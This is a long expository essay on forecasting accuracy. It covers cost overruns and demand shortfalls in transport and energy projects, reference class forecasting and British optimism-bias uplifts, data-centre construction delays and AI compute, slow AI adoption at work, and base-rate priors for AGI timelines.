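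Forecasters can make no-action forecasts checkable by stating the condition in advance. They might make one forecast of AI capabilities at the end of 2028 if a proposed law passes and another if it doesn't, then score only the one whose condition comes true. Nicolaisen and Næss effectively did this for roads by checking no-build forecasts for projects that governments had dropped or delayed. AI forecasts would have the same weakness as theirs, because legislators are more likely to drop an AI law if progress slows, so the checkable no-action forecasts would come mostly from periods of slow progress.

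## Construction delays and slow uptake

A data centre or a power line is often finished late even though everyone involved wants it on time, unlike the training run that Anthropic delayed on purpose. Once it is finished, people may take years to start using it. A forecaster who correctly predicts what AI can do may still get the date of its effects wrong by leaving out either delay.

### Over budget and late

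Auditors measure cost overruns much as they measure traffic errors: actual cost minus budget, divided by budget. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, gives averages for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. He removes inflation and uses the budget at the time of the decision to build:

| Kind of project | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
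|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 points |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 points |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 points |

Nine out of ten projects went over budget, and cost estimates did not improve over 70 years. Flyvbjerg had data on both cost and ridership for 12 urban railways. On average, these railways cost 40.3 percent more than planned and carried 47.8 percent fewer passengers, so the cost per passenger was about 2.7 times as high as planned.

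Projects that take longer also tend to have larger overruns. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2004), in *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?*, fitted a line to 101 projects that took less than 13 years from decision to opening:

overrun in percent = 0.4 + 4.64 × years

They conclude that a year of delay costs $46 million on a billion-dollar project. But the equation compares long projects with short ones, and a project can take ten years because it is difficult, not because it is late. *Different Cost Performance* (2013), a Dutch study, examines length and delay separately. It finds that overruns rise at a similar rate, 3.74 percentage points for each year of project length, but it finds no statistically significant difference between delayed projects (18.5 percent over budget) and the others (10.0 percent).

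Records of schedules are scarcer. Hurley, writing for Boston University, describes a study of 662 energy projects that ran 40 percent over budget and almost two years late on average. Nuclear plants had the largest average cost overrun, 102.5 percent, and gas-fired plants also did badly. Solar farms and transmission lines often finished early or under budget. Software can also run late. One company's 106 software projects took twice as long as estimated on average, a pace ratio of 0.5.

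### The worst projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), includes that software study in its review. Their own data cover 5,392 IT projects, whose overruns follow a power law. In a power law, the share of projects with an overrun above x is proportional to x^(−α), so a small α means many extreme cases. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compares 23 types of project and finds that only IT has an α of 1 or less.

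strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* quotes a figure from Flyvbjerg and his co-author Gardner that 18 percent of IT projects go more than 50 percent over budget. The table below starts from that share and compares a power law with α = 1 to a bell curve centred on zero overrun.

| Overrun above | Bell curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 18% |
| 100% | 3.4% | 9% |
| 200% | 0.01% | 4.5% |
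| 400% | practically none | 2.3% |

A manager who assumes a bell curve will expect a 200 percent overrun in one project in 8,000, but the power law gives one in 22. If α is 1 or below, the theoretical average overrun is infinite, so the average of a sample keeps rising as the sample grows. Real overruns have a limit because at some point the company cancels the project or goes bankrupt.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues suggest that the extreme cases arise because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so one faulty component forces changes in many others. Their simulation of this process produces a similar pattern, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

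### Critics of the overrun figures

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, reject both the method behind the transport figures and the conclusion that optimism and deception explain them. They would measure overruns from the budget when the construction contract is signed rather than from an earlier budget, which usually makes the overrun smaller. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, reply that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging contractors. To judge decisions, they use the earlier budget, for the same reason Flyvbjerg uses the traffic forecast at approval. They agree that their sample is not representative, but expect the missing projects to be worse.

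In Sweden, the size of the measured cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate is used as the baseline. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed the projects in the country's investment plans and found that costs rose by an average of 28 percent between the early and late planning stages, but by only 7 percent from the final go-ahead to completion. He adjusted for construction prices, which rose faster than general inflation, so the increases would be larger if adjusted for general inflation instead. Sweden rarely drops a project once it is in the plan, so the effective decision comes long before the final go-ahead.

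Eliasson also found that the most common cost change during planning was close to zero. A minority of projects with huge increases accounted for most of the average increase. Other countries have had smaller averages too. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites Odeck's figure of 7.9 percent for Norwegian roads. The 20 to 45 percent in Flyvbjerg's table therefore seems to be a fair warning for large projects at an early stage, but it doesn't apply everywhere.

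### Are half of the new data centres late?

A similar dispute about baselines arose over AI data centres in 2026. The research firm Sightline Climate tracks 777 large data centres announced since 2024, with a total capacity of 190 gigawatts (GW), according to Utility Dive's *Sightline Climate launches PowerStack newsletter* (2026). At least 16 GW was due to open in 2026. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, but only about 5 GW was under construction early in the year. Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the year's capacity to be late.

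Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* adds that 26 percent of the 110 projects due in 2025 were also late. It describes the 16 GW as nearly triple what the industry built that year. So if half of it is delayed, the remaining 8 GW will still be roughly 40 percent more than the industry built in 2025.

Figures from a second firm, Currence, appeared in July, but they probably come from the same dataset and so don't independently support the estimate. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports the same 777 sites, 190 GW, 16 GW and 5 GW from Currence.

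Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data-centre forecasts, strongly disagree in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They say that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that most of the "delayed" capacity was never going to open in 2026 because its developers had no financing, equipment or grid connection. Over six months, their own 2026 forecast for North America had changed by only about 1 percent for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for leased sites.

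Sightline counts projects once they are announced, while SemiAnalysis leaves a project out until it has, say, land, equipment on order or a grid agreement. As with Swedish roads, starting the count later gives smaller errors. Neither estimate can be checked until the year's capacity has been counted, and a forecast that stays the same for six months can still be wrong. But anyone who forecasts computing power by adding up announced projects should expect actual capacity to fall well short of the total.

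Later reports mostly describe a boom. Vincent (2026), citing the property firm CBRE, puts capacity in the main US markets at 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4 percent vacant. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledges the delays and local bans but finds that new construction is still growing fast.

### Two late data centres

Some delays come from impossible schedules. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to finish the first 50 megawatts (MW) of a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius in four months, and 100 MW by the end of the year. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took longer than putting up the building. In mid-December about 25 MW was running, 75 percent below forecast. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW took 10 to 11 months, which they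 still consider very fast for the industry.

Permits and local opposition can cause much longer delays. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus in New Mexico, powered by its own gas turbines, that would start running at the end of 2026. In March 2026 the state's land office refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and the environment department, which had received about 7,155 comments, ordered a public hearing. In April Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas from the pipeline. In June Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects it in 2029.

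Opponents rarely stop projects already under way, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. They more often stop proposals that exist only on paper. At least 12 states had bills for a moratorium on new data centres by April 2026, but mostly in places where little was planned. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW of planned capacity. Sightline's Olivia Wang takes opposition more seriously, calling it "a true material driver of attrition". Latitude Media gives the example of a $1 billion project in Michigan whose developers withdrew after months of protests over water, electricity and secrecy.

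### From late buildings to late AI

Suppose the computing power available for AI grows fourfold a year. If all new capacity arrives late, the amount available on a given date is:

available computing power = planned computing power × 4^(−delay in years)

A six-month delay halves it, since 4^0.5 is 2. This sounds drastic, but the missing half arrives six months later, so a threshold that depends only on computing power also moves by six months. If better algorithms keep making each unit of computing power three times as useful every year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the threshold moves by less:

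| Delay to all new capacity | Share available on the planned date | Delay to the threshold if algorithms keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 1.7 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 3.3 months |
| 12 months | 25% | 6.7 months |
| 24 months | 6% | 13.4 months |

The true delay is probably somewhere between the first and last columns, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

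Sightline's upper estimate would have a smaller effect than the six-month row shows, because it concerns only half of the year's new capacity. If computing power is planned to rise from 1 to 4 in a year and half of the increase is late, it reaches only 2.5 by the end of the year, a level the plan would have reached about four months earlier. This treats gigawatts and computing power as proportional, though newer chips do more with each watt. The leading AI companies may lose less time, because Wang found that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers.

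Forecasts based on announced projects should be corrected for construction delays. A forecast that extends the past growth of computing power already includes such delays, because builders were late in earlier years too, so it should be corrected only for years in which delays get longer.

### How much electricity will AI need?

Before a data centre can use the grid, its developer asks the utility or grid operator for a connection. Planners use these requests to forecast demand and decide which power plants and lines to build. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for more than 410 GW from large users, over 87 percent of that from data centres. Texas's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the requests as "phantom" demand, but adding even the remaining 100 GW or so to the record would more than double it.

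S&P Global (2026) forecasts that data centres in Texas will draw 13.5 GW from the grid in 2026, 35.9 percent more than in 2025. At that growth rate, they would take almost 11 more years to draw as much power as developers had already requested.

Part of the excess is double counting. Latitude Media reports that developers often pursue many sites in parallel to see which gets permits and power first. Suppose a developer needs one 500 MW site and applies to four utilities. The utilities' forecasts then include a combined 2,000 MW, of which 1,500 MW will never exist. If the four sites are equally likely to be chosen, each utility could count 125 MW, and the total would be right. But each utility will have to supply either 500 MW or nothing, so a forecast that is accurate for the country may be useless for deciding whether to build a particular power line.

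Texas tried to solve this by making requests harder to make. A new law requires developers to show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept limits on their electricity use in emergencies. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative requests then began to slow down.

These are both infrastructure demand forecasts and AI forecasts, and the track records of the two kinds suggest opposite corrections. Data-centre developers compete for scarce grid connections much as rail promoters compete for grants, so their requests are likely to be too high. But forecasts of AI revenue have been much too low, and a planner who expects modest demand for AI could build too little. The right correction depends on whether a utility started from developers' requests or from a forecast of AI use. Industrial Info Resources' *As Data Center Construction Plans Soar, U.S. Electric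 Utilities Race to Serve* puts planned data-centre projects in North America at more than $5 trillion, so mistakes in either direction could be expensive.

New power supply can also be late. According to Patrizio, sites that plan to generate some or all of their own electricity make up fewer than 10 percent of announced data centres but nearly half the capacity. Many of the largest projects therefore depend on finishing a power plant as well as a data centre. The Boston University study found a significantly higher risk of cost escalation for energy projects above 1,561 MW, and some announced campuses would need more than that.

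### Ramp-up

Promoters object to first-year counts because use of a new railway or bridge takes time to climb to its settled level, a period called ramp-up. A manager of Eurotunnel, which runs the Channel Tunnel, made this objection in a 1999 letter to Flyvbjerg. Some travellers keep their old habits for a while, and new lines often have technical problems. Bangkok's Skytrain fits this argument because it later filled up.

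Many forecasts allow for ramp-up. A forecaster might predict 100,000 passengers a day in the long run, but only 50 percent of that in the first year and 80 percent in the second. If 40,000 people a day use the line in its first year, ridership is 20 percent below the forecast for that year and 60 percent below the long-run figure. An auditor who compares first-year ridership with the long-run figure judges the forecast too early, but comparing it with the first-year forecast tests two assumptions at once, how high ridership will eventually be and how quickly it will get there.

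Flyvbjerg answers the manager with cases in which demand stayed below the forecast for years. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, Eurostar trains carried only 45 percent of the passengers forecast for the opening year. Traffic on Britain's Humber Bridge was about half of the forecast after 16 years, and Denmark's New Little Belt Bridge needed more than 20 years to reach its forecast. On several of the American railways in Pickrell's audit, ridership fell. First-year counts can also be too high, because some people come just to see the new bridge or railway. In its first month, the Øresund Bridge between Denmark and Sweden had 19 percent more road traffic than in the same month a year later.

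Flyvbjerg chose these examples from projects that had started badly, so they can't show how common recovery is. In Standard & Poor's database, toll-road traffic rose only from 77 to 80 percent of forecast in five years, closing about an eighth of the gap. Traffic does ramp up, but promoters who use ramp-up to explain a large shortfall are usually too hopeful.

### Many users, few work tasks

AI seems to be in its own ramp-up. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion across its products in September 2026. The leading companies' revenue has also grown much faster than forecasters expected. Use at work is still low by comparison. AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, although most LEAP panelists had expected only about 4 percent. Todd forecast 12 percent by 2027 and thinks this could still be on track.

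Many workers can use AI while it assists with only a small share of tasks. If half of all workers use AI, but only for one task in nine, it assists with about 5.6 percent of tasks. If it saves 30 percent of the time on each of those tasks, it saves about 1.7 percent of all working time, and output rises by that much only if people spend the saved time on equally useful work. An effect of this size, spread over several years, is hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations.

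No large effect on GDP or employment has appeared so far, which fits this calculation. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, and called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Most of the effect he could measure therefore came from building AI infrastructure rather than from using AI.

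### Do organisations set the pace?

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and its performance on open-ended tasks.

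An insurance company shows why this could be right. Suppose a new model can assess claims as well as the company's staff. Before using it, the company has to connect it to old databases, decide who is responsible for mistakes, satisfy the regulator and change people's jobs. The first step is an IT project, and a few of these overrun by a very large amount. Improving the model won't speed up the regulator's work proportionally.

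One objection is that forecasters already expected slow adoption, and both use at work and revenue exceeded their forecasts. Better models could also shorten some of the steps, for example by writing the software that connects the models to the old databases. New companies can skip other steps because they have no old systems to replace. But 5.7 percent of tasks is still low, and exceeding a cautious forecast doesn't show that organisations are no longer the main obstacle.

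The stronger objection is that if AI research speeds up, capabilities can advance quickly while most offices barely change. A few AI companies can adopt their own tools long before hospitals or insurers do, and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed suggests that this is happening. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it leads to superintelligence.

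This argument therefore matters much more for adoption forecasts than for AI timelines. Suppose AI becomes able to do most office work in 2029, and firms then need between 3 and 15 years to reorganise around it. The economic effect would arrive between 2032 and 2044. A two-year change in the capability date would shift both ends of that range by two years, which is small compared with the 12 years of uncertainty about adoption. If a forecast gives only one date for "transformative AI", nobody will be able to tell later whether it was wrong about the technology or the firms.

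## Reference class forecasting in infrastructure

Reference class forecasting uses the cost overruns of past projects to correct the estimate for a new one. Overruns on large projects vary widely, but their pattern is regular enough for planners to make this correction. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and since 2004 the British government has required a version of it for the costs of large transport projects.

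### Kahneman's school curriculum

Kahneman once worked with a team of academics and teachers on a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long they thought the project would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

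*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells this story to explain two ways of forecasting. The estimates of 18 to 30 months came from the inside view, like the psychology students' predictions about their theses. The expert's second answer came from the outside view, which means ignoring the details of the project and looking at how similar projects turned out. He already knew about the other teams when he wrote down his first estimate, but hadn't thought of them.

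The outside view also gives a range of outcomes, including failure. If the teams that finished did so at an even rate between seven and ten years, half of all teams would have finished by nine and a half years. Someone who left out the teams that failed would have put that halfway point at eight and a half years.

One expert's memory of a few teams is weak evidence, but experiments support the same conclusion. In one, new college students expected on average to do better than 84 percent of their peers. Another group first had to state their own entrance scores and those of their peers. This lowered their average expectation by 20 percent, though they were still overconfident.

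### Three steps

Flyvbjerg describes the method in three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Compare the new project with this distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The curriculum expert used past outcomes directly, in years. This works badly for construction costs, because a list of what other railways cost says little about a line of a different length. Transport planners therefore use past errors. They keep the engineers' detailed estimate and add a percentage, called an uplift:

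budget = estimate × (1 + uplift)

The uplift depends on how much risk of an overrun the client will accept. Of the 172 roads in the original British reference class, 80 percent had an overrun of 32 percent or less. A client who accepts a 20 percent risk therefore adds 32 percent to the estimate. The uplift falls to 15 percent if the client accepts a 50 percent risk, and rises to 45 percent if the client accepts only a 10 percent risk.

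Flyvbjerg recommends the 50 percent level only for clients who can tolerate a lot of risk or who pay for many projects and can use savings on some to cover overruns on others. A town building its only tram line needs a larger reserve.

### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of these uplifts was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plans for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25 percent, for risk and optimism, for a total of £319 million. That looked too low, because half of the 46 rail projects in the reference class had overrun by more than 40 percent. Arup calculated the first two budgets below, and the third follows from Flyvbjerg's figures for rail.

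| Accepted risk of overrun | Uplift | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £357 million |
| 20% | 57% | £400 million |
| 10% | 68% | £428 million |

(Flyvbjerg's paper makes a slip in a similar example. It adds 57 percent to a £300 million metro and gets £504 million, which is the result for 68 percent. The right figure is £471 million.)

Arup thought even these budgets might be too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects ready for final approval, and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage. The guidance allowed smaller uplifts for promoters who could show they managed risk unusually well, but Arup found little evidence of that.

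Edinburgh never built Line 2 as planned, so there is no exact final cost to compare. The tram line that opened in 2014 covers most of the same route, from the city centre to the airport, and cost about £776 million, nearly twice the £400 million budget that was supposed to be enough four times out of five. Inflation explains part of the gap, and some of the money went on a section towards Leith that the city had postponed. One overrun can't refute a method that gives every budget some chance of being exceeded, but a promoter who relied on the £400 million would still have been badly short.

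### Official adoption and a revision

The British rules began with the Treasury, whose *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells officials to adjust estimates of costs, benefits and duration using data from past or similar projects. The Department for Transport then commissioned Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to produce *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004), and local authorities had to apply its uplifts when they asked for funding. The department's current cost guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, still requires an outside view.

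Denmark soon followed. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven more governments that have used the method on individual projects. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, but it has not become common in the United States.

A much larger set of data arrived with Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a study for the ministry based partly on Flyvbjerg's expanded database. The rail class grew from 46 projects to 355 and the road class from 172 to 977. These are the uplifts at final approval:

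| Kind of project | 50% risk, 2004 | 50% risk, 2020 | 20% risk, 2004 | 20% risk, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 40% | 19% | 57% | 60% |
| Roads | 15% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 20% | 55% | 62% |

The rail uplift at 50 percent risk fell by more than half. With the new uplift, the Edinburgh tram's budget at that level would have been £303 million, less than the promoter's own £319 million. The promoter's budget was therefore too optimistic by the old table but slightly higher than necessary by the new one. The 2020 study also gives uplifts for earlier stages of planning. For a rail project at the first stage, the uplift at 20 percent risk is 121 percent, which would have given the tram a budget of £564 million.

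The ministry asked outside academics to check the study. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, found it rigorous overall but wanted economic appraisals to use the average overrun instead of the median (the 50 percent level). For rail, a few huge overruns pull the average up to 30 percent, while the median is 19 percent. If a ministry added 19 percent to the estimate for each of many similar-sized railways, about half would stay within budget, but the whole programme would cost about 9 percent more than budgeted. This is a problem for Flyvbjerg's advice that clients with many projects can use the 50 percent level.

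### Did the estimates get better?

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) is the main test. It examined 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019, and found an average cost overrun of 5 percent. An earlier review for the Treasury had found 38 percent for 50 large public projects from the previous 20 years.

The comparison is rough because the government no longer held the older records, so Park had to take the 38 percent from the earlier review, which apparently wasn't limited to transport. A larger budget also shrinks the measured overrun even if construction doesn't change. Suppose roads still cost 38 percent more than the engineers' estimate. An uplift of 15 percent would reduce the overrun to 20 percent (1.38 / 1.15 = 1.20), and an uplift of 32 percent would reduce it to about 5 percent, which is what Park found. Park says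 the ministry budgets at the 50 percent level, which would mean the smaller uplift, but according to Flyvbjerg, the ministry typically accepts only a 20 percent risk on large local projects, which would mean the larger one. The uplift could therefore explain either about half of the improvement or nearly all of it.

That would still count as success, because the aim was a realistic budget, not a cheaper road. But the method reduced bias much more than it reduced the spread of results. Individual projects ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Privately financed projects did no better than before, at 9 percent over budget compared with 1 percent in the earlier review, though there were only 8 of them in the new group and 11 in the old.

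Park also compared Britain with 68 American projects whose planners had not used reference classes. In Britain, 62 percent of projects (24 of 39) stayed within budget, against a target of 50 percent. In the United States, 53 percent did, against a target of 70 percent. If the true chance in Britain were one half, 24 or more projects would stay within budget by luck about one time in ten. The American shortfall is too large to attribute to luck. However, the average American overrun was only 8 percent, and in Sweden, which has used reference classes only on individual projects, costs rose by an average of 7 percent after the final go-ahead, so late estimates can evidently be fairly accurate without reference classes.

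The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports a similar figure for British rail, where cost estimates rose by only 7 percent on average with the uplifts and contingencies then in use. This shows that the corrected estimates were reasonable, but not how much the correction had helped, because it was not a before-and-after test.

Most of the other evidence comes from single projects or from researchers who applied the method to projects that had already finished. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles, including these:

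| Projects | Result |
|---|---|
| 420 public buildings in Turkey | More accurate before design; regression did better after it |
| One construction project, with four possible classes | Beat two standard methods, but only when the class was similar enough |
| One Danish megaproject, followed over several years | No improvement |
| 110 transport projects in Iceland | No urgent need, because existing forecasts worked well |
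| 9 American nuclear plants being dismantled | Mixed |
| 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank | Would have stopped some bad projects, but also some good ones |

Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010) studied an Australian road authority in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*. They found that adding a reference class to the usual fixed contingency improved the estimates. Analysing each project's own risks could do better still, though the sample for that method was small.

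Tests on finished projects can make reference class forecasting look more accurate than it is. If researchers calculate the average overrun of 50 roads and then use it to correct the estimates for the same 50 roads, the average error is bound to disappear. A fair test uses roads that were left out of the calculation. De Reyck and colleagues called for such tests in 2021, along with a comparison of the official predictions since 2004 with actual costs. It is a little surprising that this was still needed, since planners who use the method are supposed to check forecasts against outcomes.

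### Corrections for demand

Nearly all of this concerns costs. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors proposed the same correction for traffic and ridership in their 2005 audit. The Treasury's guidance also covers benefits, but Park notes that the transport ministry applies it only to costs. Among the studies that Cantarelli and colleagues summarise, the closest to a demand correction is a model of an airport project that combined a reference class with experts' judgements of costs and demand. None of these studies compares ridership forecasts from before and after the method was introduced.

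The 2020 British study did at least provide the figures for one. It measures benefits as passengers on railways and vehicles on roads:

| Class | Projects | Median difference from forecast | Shortfall to allow for at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, all countries | 132 | −30% | −64% |
| Rail, UK only | 14 | −4% | −36% |
| Roads, UK only | 219 | −1% | −22% |
| Bridges and tunnels, all countries | 53 | −14% | −47% |

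For a British railway with a forecast of 100,000 passengers a day, the international reference class gives a median of 70,000, and the British class gives 96,000. Oxford Global Projects recommends the international class because the British one has fewer than 20 projects, which it considers too few. This is statistically reasonable, but the difference between the two groups only just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053), so British forecasts may in fact be better. Forecasts for British roads need almost no correction for bias, though planners should still allow for a wide range of outcomes.

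### Ranking projects

If a government adds 15 percent to the estimated cost of every road, the best road on the list is still the best. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that a uniform uplift therefore can't change which projects a government picks, as long as it picks the same number. The uplift does help the government predict the total bill. Uplifts can improve the choice of projects only if they differ between classes whose biases are known in advance.

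Suppose a railway and a road each have an estimated cost of £100 million, with benefits of £180 million for the railway and £170 million for the road. Before any uplift, the railway has the higher ratio of benefits to costs, 1.8 against 1.7. With the 2004 uplifts at 50 percent risk, the road has the higher ratio, 1.48 against 1.29. With the 2020 uplifts, the railway is ahead again, 1.51 against 1.47. Using different uplifts for rail and road can improve the ranking, but only if the data behind them are good. TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017) quotes a related warning from British actuaries that "massive contingency allowances" distort comparisons between projects.

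An uplift also can't identify the few projects that will go badly wrong, such as the minority that caused most of the cost growth during planning in Eliasson's Swedish data. For example, nine of ten projects estimated at £100 million each might stay on budget while the tenth costs £380 million. A 28 percent uplift would get the total right, but it would give each of the nine £28 million too much and leave the tenth £252 million short. Eliasson's main advice is to reconsider projects when their costs rise. He also cites Norway, where outside reviews of early cost estimates greatly reduced overruns.

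### Padding and gaming

Builders say that managers will spend a project's reserve simply because it is there. Flyvbjerg accepts the risk and recommends tight contracts and strict cost control, and Cantarelli and colleagues cite proposals to keep the reserve where project managers cannot easily draw on it. In Park's results, more than half of the British projects finished under budget, and the median was 5 percent under, so managers did not always spend the whole reserve. They may still have spent part of it, and nobody knows what the same projects would have cost with smaller budgets.

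Promoters can also lower their estimates to offset the uplift. A promoter who knows that officials will add 40 percent and wants a final figure of £100 million can submit an estimate of £71 million. The low estimate will later add a larger overrun to the reference class and raise the uplift in the next edition, but promoters can then cut their estimates again. Correcting estimates by their past errors has this weakness because the result still depends on the estimate submitted, whereas the curriculum expert's range of seven to ten years did not depend on his colleagues' estimates.

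Promoters can also skew the forecast through the choice of reference class, by arguing that their project is unlike the failures or by leaving the worst failures out. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend written criteria for choosing the class and a separate team to apply the uplift.

Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagree about how well the method works against deliberate slanting. Kahneman told Park that it reduces every kind of bias if an independent agency does the checking. Flyvbjerg expects little from it where promoters gain from inaccurate forecasts, unless the promoters also face penalties. Park reads the British results as support for Kahneman, but the results can't settle the disagreement without an estimate of how much of the old 38 percent was deliberate.

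### Old data

A reference class needs many finished projects, and large projects take a long time to finish, so the data are always somewhat old. The 2020 rail cost class covers 1964 to 2011, and the one for buildings goes back to 1851. Narrowing the class to recent projects makes it more relevant but smaller. In a class of 20, only four projects lie above the 80 percent mark, so one unusual project can shift the uplift considerably. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 projects enough, but De Reyck and colleagues wanted better evidence for that.

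In American transit, a reference class of old projects could have misled planners badly. A planner who relied on the rail shortfalls up to 1998 would have cut every ridership forecast by about half. The projects in the Federal Transit Administration's 2020 audit reached 92 percent of forecast ridership on average, so the uncorrected forecasts were much closer than the halved ones would have been.

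## Choosing a reference class for AI timelines

A city planning its first metro can look up how dozens of other metros turned out, but AGI forecasters have no such list because nobody has built AGI before. Some instead use a class of events, such as attempts to develop ambitious technologies or solve famous mathematical problems, and estimate how often these succeed in a given year. Others use a class of earlier forecasts and adjust new forecasts for the errors found in the earlier ones, as transport planners do with uplifts.

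### How often do ambitious projects succeed?

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines a forecaster who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956, and who has learned only how much effort the field was putting in and that AGI had not arrived. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what probability this forecaster should give to AGI arriving in the coming year.

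A traditional answer is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as one try, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI was 1 in 66 for the next year and 20 percent by 2036. Davidson rejects the rule because in 1956, with no failures yet, it would have given an even chance of AGI in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

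He therefore replaces the one-half with a lower first-year probability, p, taken from a reference class:

chance next year = 1 / (n + 1/p)

With p at 1/2, this is Laplace's rule again. A p of 1/300 means an even chance of success within the first 299 years. The smaller p is, the less a failure changes the estimate, because someone who expected a very long wait learns little from one more year without success. (The full model also has a setting for how much each failure counts. This formula uses the value he prefers.)

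To get the chance over several years, multiply the yearly chances of failure together and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

chance within m years = m / (n + 1/p + m − 1)

For the 16 years from 2020 to 2036, this gives 4.2 percent with p at 1/300 and 12 percent with p at 1/50, the same as in Davidson's own table. By the end of 2026 there had been 70 failures:

| First-year probability | Basis | Chance in 2027 | Chance by end of 2036 | Even chance by |
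|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Laplace's rule | 1.4% | 12% | 2097 |
| 1/50 | Ambitious technologies, optimistic reading | 0.83% | 7.8% | 2145 |
| 1/170 | Famous mathematical conjectures | 0.42% | 4.0% | 2265 |
| 1/300 | Ambitious technologies, cautious reading | 0.27% | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1/3000 | Ambitious technologies, lowest reading | 0.03% | 0.3% | 5095 |

The values 1/300 and 1/50 come from the same reference class. Moving from the first to the second triples the chance for 2027, from 1 in 370 to 1 in 120, and brings the date when the chance reaches 50% forward by 250 years.

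### Where the first-year probability comes from

Davidson considers four classes and calls all his arguments from them fairly weak. He thinks the most relevant is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out the fields that failed, he also gives more cautious readings. A second class, technologies that transformed work and society, suggests a p below 1/130, assuming there have been two. He also checks that his method would not predict too many breakthroughs at once. If scientists are now trying to build ten transformative technologies and we expect less than half of one per decade, p should be below 1/100.

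The best data, from AI Impacts, are on mathematical conjectures, but he considers these the least relevant class because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. A reference class can also go out of date because of the technology being forecast, as this one has. At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians would solve about one conjecture every 20 months from a list of a hundred famous ones. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Most were probably less famous than those in the data, but a rate measured on human mathematicians clearly no longer describes how fast people and AI together solve problems.

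Reviewers of the report suggested other reference classes. One was "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. Another was based on the time from the first idea for a technology to its realisation, such as the time between Charles Babbage's designs for a computer and Alan Turing. The first class would presumably give a much lower p than the second, and it is hard to say which one AGI belongs to.

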